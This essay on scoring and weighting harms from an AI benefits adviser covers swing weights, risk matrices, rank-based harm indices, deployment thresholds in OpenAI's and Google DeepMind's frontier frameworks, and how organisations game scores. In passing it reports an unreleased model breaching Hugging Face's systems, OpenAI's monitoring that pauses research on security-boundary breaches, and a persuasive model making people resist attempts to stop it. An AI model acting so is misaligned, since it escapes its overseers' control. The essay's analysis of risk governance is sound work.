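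People often set weights by general importance without fully accounting for the range of outcomes. In two experiments, Fischer (1995) found that when people were asked directly about importance, their weights did not respond to the range. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports experiments in which people did adjust their weights, but by less than the theory requires. Explaining the principle may not be enough, since Parnell and Trainor found that students said they understood swing weights and then went back to importance for measures they thought they knew well. The agency should therefore print both ends of each range in the question and ask the director to give a reason for each answer.

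The problem can arise with AI. In *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*, Dubljevic, List and colleagues asked 19 experts to compare four policies, from keeping today's cars to allowing only regulated fleets of self-driving ones. The experts assigned points to 21 harms and benefits by importance, such as deaths, time lost in traffic and jobs lost by drivers, and the researchers rescaled each expert's points to total 100. They concluded that regulated private cars or regulated fleets would probably do less harm than either the status quo or an unregulated rollout. But an expert who gave deaths a high weight because deaths are terrible, rather than because the number of deaths differs greatly between the four policies, would have distorted the totals.

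### The agency's totals

The usual formula multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results:

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of attribute i, and vᵢ is the option's value on it. For speed, the director treats each percentage point as equally useful, so 60% is worth 0, 70% is worth 1/3 and 90% is worth 1.

| Option | Autonomy | Trust | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | **0.65** |
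| B | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.10 | **0.70** |
| C | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | **0.55** |

Option B wins narrowly. The totals leave out cost, so the director still has to compare them with each option's price.

The analyst can convert the totals into percentage points of speed, which the director can picture. The whole 30-point range in speed is worth 0.3, so each point is worth 0.01. Moving from option A to option B improves autonomy by 0.16 and trust by 0.09, which together are worth 25 points of speed, and it reduces speed by only 20 points. The analyst can then ask whether the director would let 16 more claims in every 100 run past ten days to bring lost autonomy down from level 2 to level 1. If not, they need to revisit some of the earlier judgements.

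This check also helps answer people who doubt that anyone can say how much worse one loss is than another. Smith and Dyer cite the economist Mark Machina, who said that if asked to compare the strength of two preferences, he would ask what the question meant. A question about giving up speed is clearer because it describes a choice. Smith and Dyer show that trade-offs against money lead to the same kind of additive formula, as long as each extra dollar is worth the same, and speed can replace money here.

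The winning option depends on the value function. If the agency had skipped the questions and spaced the levels equally, at 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, option A would still score 0.65 and option C 0.55, but option B would fall to 0.625, so option A would win. The gains from moving from A to B would be worth only 17.5 points of speed, less than the 20 points given up. Equal spacing is also a value judgement, but the agency would have made it without meaning to.

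The ranking also depends on the weights. If trust and speed keep equal weights, A overtakes B when autonomy's weight falls below about 0.31, and C overtakes B when it rises above 0.76. The director's weight of 0.4 is uncomfortably close to the lower limit. If the other two swings stay at 75 points, A wins once the director lowers autonomy from 100 points to below about 69.

Other people may well do that, including claimants. Someone waiting for rent money might give speed 100 points and the two harms 60 each, and with those weights A beats B by 0.73 to 0.62. The Department for Communities and Local Government suggests running the analysis with two or more sets of weights when people can't agree on one, since they sometimes prefer the same option anyway. In this case they would not, and the director would have to explain why the agency should use its own weights over those of the people it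 serves.

The calculation also treats each option's results as certain. According to *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, a value function is enough when each option has one known result, but uncertain results require a utility function, which also reflects the decision maker's attitude to risk. If A might result in either level 2 or level 3, the director should say how they feel about that gamble instead of averaging the two values.

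### What adding assumes

Adding the attributes' values is legitimate only if the attributes are independent in the director's preferences. One condition is mutual preferential independence, which means that trade-offs between any attributes don't depend on the levels of the rest. For example, how much speed the director would give up for a better trust level should not depend on the autonomy level. Attributes can be independent in preference even if they are statistically correlated. The Department for Communities and Local Government points out that cars with smart interiors usually cost more, yet most buyers can say how much they like an interior without knowing the price.

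Rating each scale on its own, as the director did, requires a second condition, which Smith and Dyer call difference independence. An improvement on one attribute must be worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Their example of a failure is someone who, with spending held constant, values a life as its quality multiplied by the square root of its length in years. This person always prefers better health, but values the same improvement five times as much over 50 years as over two. Asked for the quality midway in value between 0.2 and 1, the person would naturally answer 0.6, but an additive formula that ranked lives correctly would put the midpoint at about 0.45. An analyst who used 0.6 in an additive formula could therefore rank the options wrongly.

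The director can test for this by considering the swing in speed twice, once with autonomy at level 0 and once at level 4. If fast settlement seems less worthwhile when claimants follow answers that contradict their own letters, the additive formula doesn't describe the director's preferences. If one scale is hard to value without looking at another, it may also mean that both count the same harm, as the agency's two scales do to a small extent.

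### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Many organisations avoid values and weights by using a risk matrix, a table that turns likelihood and severity ratings into a priority, often shown as a colour. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that little research had rigorously tested whether these tables improve decisions. They can also rank risks in the wrong order, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) illustrates with a fuel-leak example from Cox's article.

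An invented example shows how the reversal happens. The benefits agency rates likelihood "high" at 50% or more and severity "high" at 500 or more harmed claimants. A harm is green if both are low, yellow if one is high, and red if both are high.

| Harm | Likelihood | Claimants harmed | Expected number harmed | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated advice on savings | 45% | 450 | 202.5 | Green |
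| Confusing renewal letter | 80% | 100 | 80 | Yellow |
| Loss of appeal records | 10% | 800 | 80 | Yellow |

The green harm is two and a half times as large as either yellow one, but the agency would deal with it last because it falls just short of both thresholds and the matrix doesn't show how close it came. Such misrankings are most likely when frequent harms tend to be small and rare ones large, which is common.

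Defenders of the matrix reply that people don't use it as a calculator. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that a matrix gives a workshop some consistency and prompts discussion that is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". In another article, Talbot compares testing a matrix separately from the information people put into it to testing a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't show how people use the drug. Both points are reasonable, but neither justifies using the matrix's colours to decide what to fund first.

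In *Back to Basics*, Wilkinson and David (2009) say matrices are for ranking risks against one another, and object to using them to decide whether a single risk is tolerable. But in the example, the matrix gets the ranking wrong.

The matrix may still be useful for presenting information to people, although the evidence on that is mixed. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two online experiments, with 2,699 people in total, in which matrices were not always better than text. Labels that showed the uneven steps in a scale helped people understand it. The agency could show a matrix at a public meeting as long as it prioritized its own work by likelihood times value.

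### Methods that use only ranks

Other researchers try to avoid choosing values by keeping only the order of severity. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) do this with 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, each recording a type of harm and the group that suffered it. They argue that annotators may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss without agreeing on how much worse.

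However, their method ranks the groups of people affected, not the harms. In their example ranking, artists and other content creators are lowest and the general public is highest. To score a harm, they plot the cumulative share of its incidents against the rank of the group affected and take the area under the curve. Political and economic harm scores highest, at 0.85. Loss of autonomy scores only 0.53, partly because many of its incidents affected artists. Under this ranking, a painter's loss of all control over their work would count for less than a minor intrusion on a member of the public.

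Vei and colleagues tested how much the results depended on the order of the groups, which reflects whose suffering matters more. Up to five random swaps between neighbouring groups hardly changed the ranking of harms, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But larger disagreements about the order could change the results substantially, as the score for autonomy ranged from 0.19 to 0.80 when any order was allowed.

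This method also partly assumes equal spacing, because the curve rises by the same amount at each rank. The score is in effect a rescaled average rank, so a harm that falls half on the second-ranked group and half on the fourth gets the same score as one that falls entirely on the third. Because the numbers come from a formula instead of a person, they are harder to notice and to dispute.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* applies the same score to the severity levels in the MIT AI Incident Tracker. For direct harm, malicious content ranks first among ten categories and environmental harm ranks last. The paper also adds an index based on Lorenz zonoids, geometric shapes that extend the curves economists use to study inequality. The index measures how unevenly a category's incidents are spread over the five severity levels, with direct, indirect and inferred harm combined.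 It reverses the positions of the two categories, putting environmental harm first and malicious content last.

The reversal occurs because nearly all the tracker's ratings for environmental harm are at the lowest level, and a distribution is most uneven when every incident is at the same level, whether that level is negligible or catastrophic. The paper warns that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity, but it still suggests that the index can help identify categories that need closer attention. That seems doubtful when a category can rank first because almost none of its incidents were serious.

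### Taking the average or the maximum

Greenberg and colleagues propose measurement trees, which show the combining rule at every step, but someone still has to choose the rule. Their main example is the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), a pilot instrument from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It scores from 0 to 10 the risk that an AI system is invalid or unreliable, using scripted tests, attempts to make the system fail, and sessions with ordinary users.

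A meal-planning system scored 6.30 on the scripted tests, 3.39 on the attempts to make it fail and 2.80 with ordinary users. CoRIx takes the highest of the three, so the overall score was 6.30, whereas the mean would have been about 4.2. Taking the maximum prevents two good results from hiding a bad one, but it also means the overall score can depend on the weakest evidence. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores came from small samples, and that the scripted tests may not have resembled real use.

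The benefits agency would face the same choice if it combined its two harms into one figure. Averaging the values gives 0.5 for option A, 0.85 for B and 0.75 for C. Taking the worse value for each option gives 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, so C falls from second place to a tie with A because its perfect result on autonomy no longer counts. Using the worse value suits a director who wants to avoid any serious failure, while a weighted sum, such as the average, suits one who wants the most good overall.

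### Losses that should not be traded

Some people will object to the whole calculation. On the agency's weights, an option with autonomy at level 4, trust at level 0 and 90% of claims settled within ten days would score 0.6 and beat staff-only service. A critic can say that no amount of speed makes up for a service in which many claimants follow the adviser even when their own letters contradict it. The critic may mean that judgement and speed have no common measure, or that they can be compared but a public body has no right to trade one for the other.

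Germany's code of ethics for automated driving takes this kind of position. Dubljevic and colleagues quote it as saying that "protection of individuals takes precedence over all utilitarian considerations". The code also rules out automated driving if attacks on the system could do enough harm to "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport", which treats the loss of public trust as a harm that other benefits can't offset. Dubljevic and colleagues complain that the code doesn't explain how to carry this out.

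Absolute priority is hard to accept. If any gain in autonomy outranked any gain in speed, the agency would have to choose option C even if B did worse on autonomy for only one claimant and paid everyone a month sooner. Claimants themselves make such trades when they take a quick answer because the rent is due.

A more moderate answer is to refuse the trade only beyond a certain point. The Department for Communities and Local Government gives the example of people who toast bread of different thicknesses and feel that nothing makes up for a fixed slot. It suggests rejecting toasters with fixed slots and adding up the scores of the rest. The agency could likewise exclude any option at level 4 and trade off the attributes only among the remaining options.

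Multiplication makes the change more gradual. If the agency multiplied each option's value for autonomy by the average of its values for trust and speed, an option at level 4 for autonomy would score zero however fast it was. Option B would still score highest, at 0.51, compared with 0.38 for A and 0.25 for C.

Analysts often reply, correctly, that the director trades off the two things anyway, since choosing staff-only service makes more claimants wait. But this doesn't fully answer the critic, because someone can choose the lesser of two losses without believing that the gain cancels the loss, especially when different people gain and lose. The claimants who get their money sooner may not be the ones who stop judging for themselves. The agency should therefore publish the loss on each scale beside the total and say who suffers it.

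The director also doesn't need an exact exchange rate. If trust and speed count equally, Option B ranks first for any autonomy weight between about 0.31 and 0.76. A director who finds it absurd to set the weight at exactly 0.4 may still be confident that it lies in that range.

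## Setting the rule that links a score to a deployment decision

Option B has a slightly higher weighted total, but the director doesn't have to act on it. The agency still needs a rule for turning scores into a decision, and should write it before the results arrive. Under a trade-off rule, it deploys the option with the highest total, so enough speed can make up for any loss. Under a limit, it rejects any option whose harm exceeds a set level, however large the benefit. Under a trigger, it may deploy an option whose harm reaches a set level, but only after adding safeguards or holding a review.

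The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023), a policy on catastrophic risks from its models, set limits. OpenAI would deploy a model only if the risk was "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would develop one further only if the risk was "high" or below. The second version (2025) uses triggers. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too.

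The two versions are more similar than they look, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calls the change a large retreat from OpenAI's commitments, but concedes that under both versions the answer to a high risk is to add safeguards until it goes away. The versions differ mainly in the final check. In 2023, OpenAI had to score the model again with its safeguards in place and find it at medium. Since 2025, an internal advisory group has judged whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the decision. An outsider can more easily question a score against described levels than a judgment that safeguards are sufficient.

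### What each rule does with an uncertain score

With a trade-off rule, small errors have small effects. If forecasters move five percentage points of probability from level 2 to level 3 on the autonomy scale, option A's total falls by 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.006. But the rule depends on weights that claimants may dispute, and it sets no minimum that an option must meet.

A limit doesn't need weights, and anyone can see whether the agency kept to it. It suits harms that nobody can reverse, or that a public body has no right to trade for speed. But a small error near the limit can change the whole decision. In the invented trial, 6 of every 100 claimants under option A were at level 3 or higher, and the option as a whole would reach level 3 if that share rose to 10 in 100. If the agency scored 200 claimants under option A, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to just over 10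 in 100, so the trial hasn't quite ruled out level 3 for the option. With 800 claimants, the range would narrow to about 5 to 8.

A limit on an option's level also protects individuals less than it may seem to. If 50,000 claimants used option A and 6 in 100 were at level 3 or higher, the option would pass even though 3,000 people were at those levels.

A false alarm costs less under a trigger, because the agency pays for a safeguard or a review instead of losing the option. It can therefore set the trigger lower than it would set a limit. On the director's values, a fall from level 2 to level 3 on autonomy is as bad as losing 12 percentage points of speed. Suppose a safeguard would prevent that fall but slow down one claim in every 100. It is worth adding if:

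chance of the fall × 12 > 1

This means the chance has to be above about 8%. If the safeguard works only half the time, the chance has to be above about 17%. If it always works but lowers the speed score by six points, the chance has to be above 50%.

These figures depend on knowing how well the safeguard works, which is the weak point of any trigger, so the agency should rescore the option with the safeguard in place.

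The agency also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This is sensible when scoring a harm too low would do more damage than scoring it too high. But nobody can completely rule out any level in a forecast about thousands of people, so the agency has to say how unlikely a level must be to count as ruled out.

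### Applying a limit of level 3 to the agency

Suppose the director rules out any option that scores level 3 or above on either scale. All three options scored level 2 or below in the trial, so this rule would not eliminate any of them.

The result may differ if forecasters spread 100 points over the levels, as the experts in the Delphi study did. These invented forecasts are for the first year after a full launch:

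| Option | Autonomy: level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Chance of 3 or above on autonomy | Chance of 3 or above on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 15 | 60 | 20 | 5 | **25%** | **15%** |
| B | 20 | 60 | 17 | 3 | 0 | **3%** | **4%** |
| C | 70 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0 | **0%** | **8%** |

Option A's most likely level is still 2, but it has a one in four chance of breaking the limit on autonomy. If the director accepts up to a 10% chance of breaking the limit on each scale, option A fails and the other two pass. With a maximum of 5%, option C also fails, because longer queues might lead most claimants to doubt its answers. With a maximum of 30%, all three options pass.

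A maximum of 2% would exclude all three, since option B fails on autonomy and option C on trust. A company can decline to release its model, but a benefits agency still has to answer claimants, so its rule needs a fallback, such as using the option least likely to break the limit while staff work on the cause. Choosing the maximum is as much a value judgement as choosing the level, and the director should do it before seeing the forecasts.

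A trade-off rule can use the same spread by averaging the values of the levels. For option A's autonomy, this gives:

0.15 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.475

The averages for B and C are 0.831 and 0.95. If trust and speed keep their old values, the totals become 0.64 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.53 for C. B still ranks first, but its lead over A shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03, because B has a 20% chance of doing worse than level 1 and falling to level 2 loses a lot of value. These averages ignore the director's attitude to risk, and a director who especially fears the worst levels would mark A down further.

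### OpenAI's persuasion scale

In 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It graded the ability of a model to change what people believe or do:

| Level | How persuasive the model's content can be | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
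| Medium | Comparable to an ordinary op-ed, or a conversation with a typical person | Could help biased journalism, voter turnout campaigns and scams |
| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | Could be a weapon for controlling states and undermining democracy |

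Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, and OpenAI reasoned that a model could make persuasion up to its own skill level almost free to produce. OpenAI's persuasion scale is constructed, but it measures what a model can do, whereas the benefits agency's scales measure what happens to people.

Researchers can test the lower levels by giving some readers an op-ed and others a model's article, then comparing how much each group changes its mind. The high level is much harder to test, because OpenAI didn't define a "country-wide change agent" and nobody can rerun a national election to measure one's effect. But the limit on release fell between medium and high, so the decision depended on what was probably the hardest boundary to judge. OpenAI called its levels and thresholds speculative.

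### Why persuasion left the framework

The 2025 version tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with tools available before frontier AI), and "instantaneous or irremediable" (the harm is felt at once or cannot feasibly be remedied). Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

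OpenAI says that the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It adds that many of the challenges need solutions across society, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI content. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse.

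OpenAI doesn't say which criterion persuasion fails. It may be severity, since the definition of severe harm counts only deaths, injuries and dollars, and an election swung by manipulation might not produce enough of any of these. A lack of good tests is a less complete explanation, because the framework has separate "Research Categories" for risks that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks there but left persuasion out.

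thezvi thinks the only technical explanation is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, and argues that persuasion might meet it. If a model convinces people of something, they may not want anyone to undo the effect, and they may resist attempts to stop the model. This is a strong objection at the critical level. It is weaker for ordinary propaganda, which other people can still recognise and answer.

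*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports further criticism. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought OpenAI was wrong to downgrade the risk while models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies giving risks less priority just as their systems came closer to posing them.

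An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the decision. He told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, that it is more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a chemical attack, and that terms of service could reasonably deal with it. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn cite research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

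Testing before release is difficult, which is a good reason to monitor a system after release but a weaker reason to skip the testing. Monitoring detects harm only after it has begun, and people who have been successfully manipulated are unlikely to report it. Between testing and full release, the benefits agency can run a limited trial in a few offices, where it can observe real claimants and still withdraw the adviser easily.

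### OpenAI's rules since 2025

OpenAI included manipulation in its published policies again in May 2026, when it issued the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. The framework covers four systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first three each have three tiers, but harmful manipulation has none, and OpenAI calls its approach to it "exploratory". The company believes monitoring after deployment may suit manipulation risks better than evaluating models beforehand. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

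In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to Astra's cyber capabilities and to another unreleased model's breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans to strengthen monitoring, alignment and security but does not mention persuasion.

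The existing framework stayed in use while the work continued. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity. Two days later it released the model with stronger protections, which it described in its *Safety overview* (2026). The Critical rating therefore triggered stronger protections but did not prevent release. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* presented the company's safeguards for each stage from research to public release.

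In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and had not yet specified the safeguards that level would require. It announced the rewrite 11 days after deciding that Astra might already have reached that level. The benefits agency should decide how it will respond to level 4 before launching anything, even if level 4 seems remote.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and the EU code

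Google DeepMind added manipulation to its rules five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Before releasing such a model, the company reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

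This is also a trigger, but it has a single threshold, while OpenAI's old scale had four levels. Raters have to decide what counts as substantial, which contexts are high-stakes and how much extra harm to expect, and two careful teams could disagree about all three. The threshold does at least require the company to look for the capability, and it covers influence that builds up over several interactions.

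A single high threshold gives little warning as a model approaches it. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains to detect less extreme risks sooner. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped its low and medium levels in 2025, saying they had played no part in its operations. thezvi regretted this because the lower levels had helped people think about how dangerous each model was. For the benefits agency, levels 1 and 2 are worth keeping for the same reason, even if only level 3 can rule out an option.

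The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament feared that a draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary, according to Goldman and Kahn. The final code, published that July, names large-scale manipulation as one of four high-risk domains, as Gomez and colleagues report. Signatories must identify, assess and mitigate systemic risks. OpenAI's response lists manipulation as a systemic risk but has no levels for it.

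### When a harm has no adequate definition

A trigger works only if raters can recognise the harm and get the information they need to score it. Gomez and colleagues concluded this after applying their escalation criteria to ten incidents. The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents with an identifiable AI cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack.

Definitions were weakest for large-scale manipulation and psychological harm. Gomez and colleagues argue that when a harm lacks a clear definition, people who write thresholds use harms that are already defined instead. California's law on frontier AI, for example, uses thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A data breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would meet neither.

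Two cases show how a rule based on one severe score can fail. The deepfakes made with Grok and the psychological harm from chatbots each scored 3 in several categories but never reached 4, because the scale had no good descriptions of distress, emotional dependence or lost dignity. It also had no way to combine several 3s. The paper is not entirely consistent here, since it also says that grouping related incidents got both cases past a test that requires a 4. The sample is small, and other assessors might have judged the cases differently, but the problem with combining scores comes from the scale's design, not the sample.

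Option A has a similar profile, scoring 2 on both of the agency's scales, so a trigger set at level 3 on either scale would miss it. The agency could also require a review when an option scores 2 on both, provided the reviewers remember that the scales overlap slightly.

Gomez and colleagues also criticise rules that wait for confirmed harm. Under international health regulations, a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. The agency's autonomy scores take a year to collect, so it also needs earlier triggers. A major update to the adviser, or a jump in the number of planted errors that volunteers accept, could trigger a review before the next score is ready.

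### A combined rule for the agency

The three rules can work together. The agency could use a limit for the worst outcomes, triggers for the middle of the scale, and a trade-off among the options that remain:

| Finding on either scale | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| More than a 10% chance of level 3 or above | Does not launch the option, or replaces it if it is already running |
| Level 2 | Adds a safeguard, scores the option again and asks an outside reviewer to check the result |
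| Level 2 on both scales | Also has the reviewer consider the two harms together |
| None of these | Compares the option with the others on total value |

Option A fails at the first step. The agency could reconsider it if a redesigned version showed the relevant facts from a claimant's file beside each answer and the forecast fell to 10% or less after a new trial. Option C may continue, but because it scores level 2 on trust, the agency must work to shorten the queue. Option B passes and has the highest total, so the agency launches it.

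The rule also needs deadlines, or a review could continue for months while the adviser keeps running. When OpenAI's monitoring of its own research flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. A benefits agency can take longer, perhaps 30 days, but it should likewise move claimants to the fallback if the reviewer can't show by then that the option is below the limit.

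## How organisations game the scores

The benefits agency's combined rule protects claimants only if the scores are honest, and several groups may want option A to score well. The supplier earns more if the adviser answers everyone. The project team may have worked on that option for two years, and the finance office may have budgeted for the savings. They can raise its score without falsifying a record, by influencing the many choices involved in building and using a scale.

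### Deliberate gaming and motivated judgement

People game a score deliberately when they know it misrepresents the harm, or when they choose a rule for the result it will give. Motivated judgement is harder to spot. A rater who hopes the adviser will succeed may sincerely believe that a claimant who "had a look at the letter" compared it carefully. The same rater might have asked for more detail if they disliked the adviser.

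Gaming pushes errors in one direction, whereas honest mistakes usually go both ways. Suppose a second rater, who doesn't know which option each claimant used, rescores 100 files from option A and disagrees with the first rater on 20. If the first rater chose the lower harm level in half of those 20 files and the higher level in the rest, the disagreements look like noise. If the first rater chose the lower level in 17 of them, the cause is probably not chance, which would produce such a lopsided result in option A's favour only about once in 800 tries.

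This test can't separate deliberate gaming from motivated judgement, but the two need different remedies. The threat of punishment may deter someone who knows they are cheating, but it will do little for a rater who believes they are being fair. Hiding the option from that rater is more likely to help, though a deliberate cheat could get around this by editing the files first.

### What pressure does to a measure

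The economist Charles Goodhart, who studied British targets for the money supply, concluded that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor.

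Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, apply Goodhart's law to a target that all four UK countries adopted. Ambulances had to arrive within eight minutes for 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. Officials had clinical evidence that this could save up to 1,800 heart attack patients under 75 each year. But the estimate depended on faster arrivals improving survival. If staff record a nine-minute response as eight minutes, they improve the figures without improving the patient's chance of survival.

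Only England built the target into public star ratings, which covered ambulance services from 2002 to 2005. The government named services with no stars as failing, and their chief executives could lose their jobs. Three English services met the target in 2000–01, and 26 out of 31 met it in 2004–05. In each of the other three countries, ambulances reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time.

Hospital waiting times in England illustrate Campbell's law. In 2000 the government set ambitious limits on how long patients could wait. Waits began to fall, but hospitals' overall activity hardly increased. According to *Space, place and (waiting) time*, hospitals met the targets by treating the patients who had waited longest ahead of those with more urgent needs. The recorded waits may still have been accurate.

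### Leaving a harm out

The hospital target measured how long patients waited but not how ill they were. Ambulance services also improved most on what the star ratings measured. The ratings had no eight-minute target for less urgent emergency calls, and the share of those calls that ambulances reached within eight minutes barely changed.

At the benefits agency, leaving out either harm would change the decision. If the agency drops the autonomy scale and gives trust and speed equal weight, option A scores 0.75, option B 0.57 and option C 0.25. If it drops trust instead and keeps the other two weights in their old ratio, A scores 0.71, B 0.66 and C 0.57. Someone who wanted A to win could argue, perhaps sincerely, that autonomy is too vague to measure.

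Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare results for applicants of different sexes and races, and to publish a summary. But the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet that test, so they can avoid an audit by deciding that they don't.

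For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". It is a serious flaw in the law, because outsiders can't tell whether an employer has an honest reason for not publishing.

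Canada's published assessments are similarly hard to interpret. In *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies counted only five since the directive took effect in 2019 and reported no disciplinary action. They worked for the Treasury Board's secretariat, which runs the scheme, and suggested innocent explanations, such as the pandemic and departments not knowing about the rule. By August 2024, departments had published 22, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

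The government's first register of AI systems, published in November 2025, lists 409. The directive covers only systems that help to make administrative decisions, so the hundreds without an assessment may not all have needed one. But the public can't easily check which of the 409 did.

### Setting the top level out of reach

A scale can also make a harm look small if its worst level is extreme enough. Suppose the supplier persuades the agency's drafters to describe the worst level of lost autonomy as claimants being unable to make any decision for themselves. The director judges this to be five times as far from level 0 as the old worst level. The value of option A's outcome then rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and that of option B's rises from 0.9 to 0.98. With the old weights, A now beats B by 0.81 to 0.73, although neither option has changed.

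Adding an extreme top level changes the ranking only if the director keeps the old weight. A consistent director who was asked about the new, much larger swing would give autonomy 500 points instead of 100, and option B would lead again. But an extreme top level can also make a limit ineffective. If outcomes that used to score 3 now score 1, a limit at level 3 will no longer block them.

The people who write a scale can make its release-blocking level hard to test without meaning to cheat. On OpenAI's old persuasion scale, for example, researchers had no good way to test for the level that would have blocked a release.

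### Choosing friendly raters

Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the result, but employers still choose and pay them. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool. Some tools passed even though their audits had no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

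The auditor may have been lenient, but clients with bad results may also have kept them private. Wright and colleagues report that several audit firms described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a bad result risks a discrimination lawsuit, which its lawyers may consider a bigger danger than a city fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

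Auditors can also choose convenient data. The law allows them to use test data when there isn't enough real data, and about 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied used test data. In some cases, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores tend to produce similar results for every group, however the tool scores real applicants.

Canadian departments complete their own assessments, and IT departments often ran the early ones. In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, officials who oversee the process suggest that assessments are better when lawyers and subject specialists take part. IT staff may fail to recognise a legal or social harm even if they have no wish to game the score. For projects above the lowest level, outside experts also review the assessment. The Government of Canada (2025) describes this as a check on its integrity,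 technical soundness and ethics. At the time of the third review, departments did not have to publish the experts' reviews, so the public couldn't see the experts' objections.

### Shading option A from level 2 to level 1

Shading means choosing the more convenient of two defensible levels. With the director's weight and values for autonomy, shading option A from level 2 to level 1 adds:

0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16

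A one-level change on one scale raises option A's total from 0.65 to 0.81, putting it ahead of option B, which stays at 0.70.

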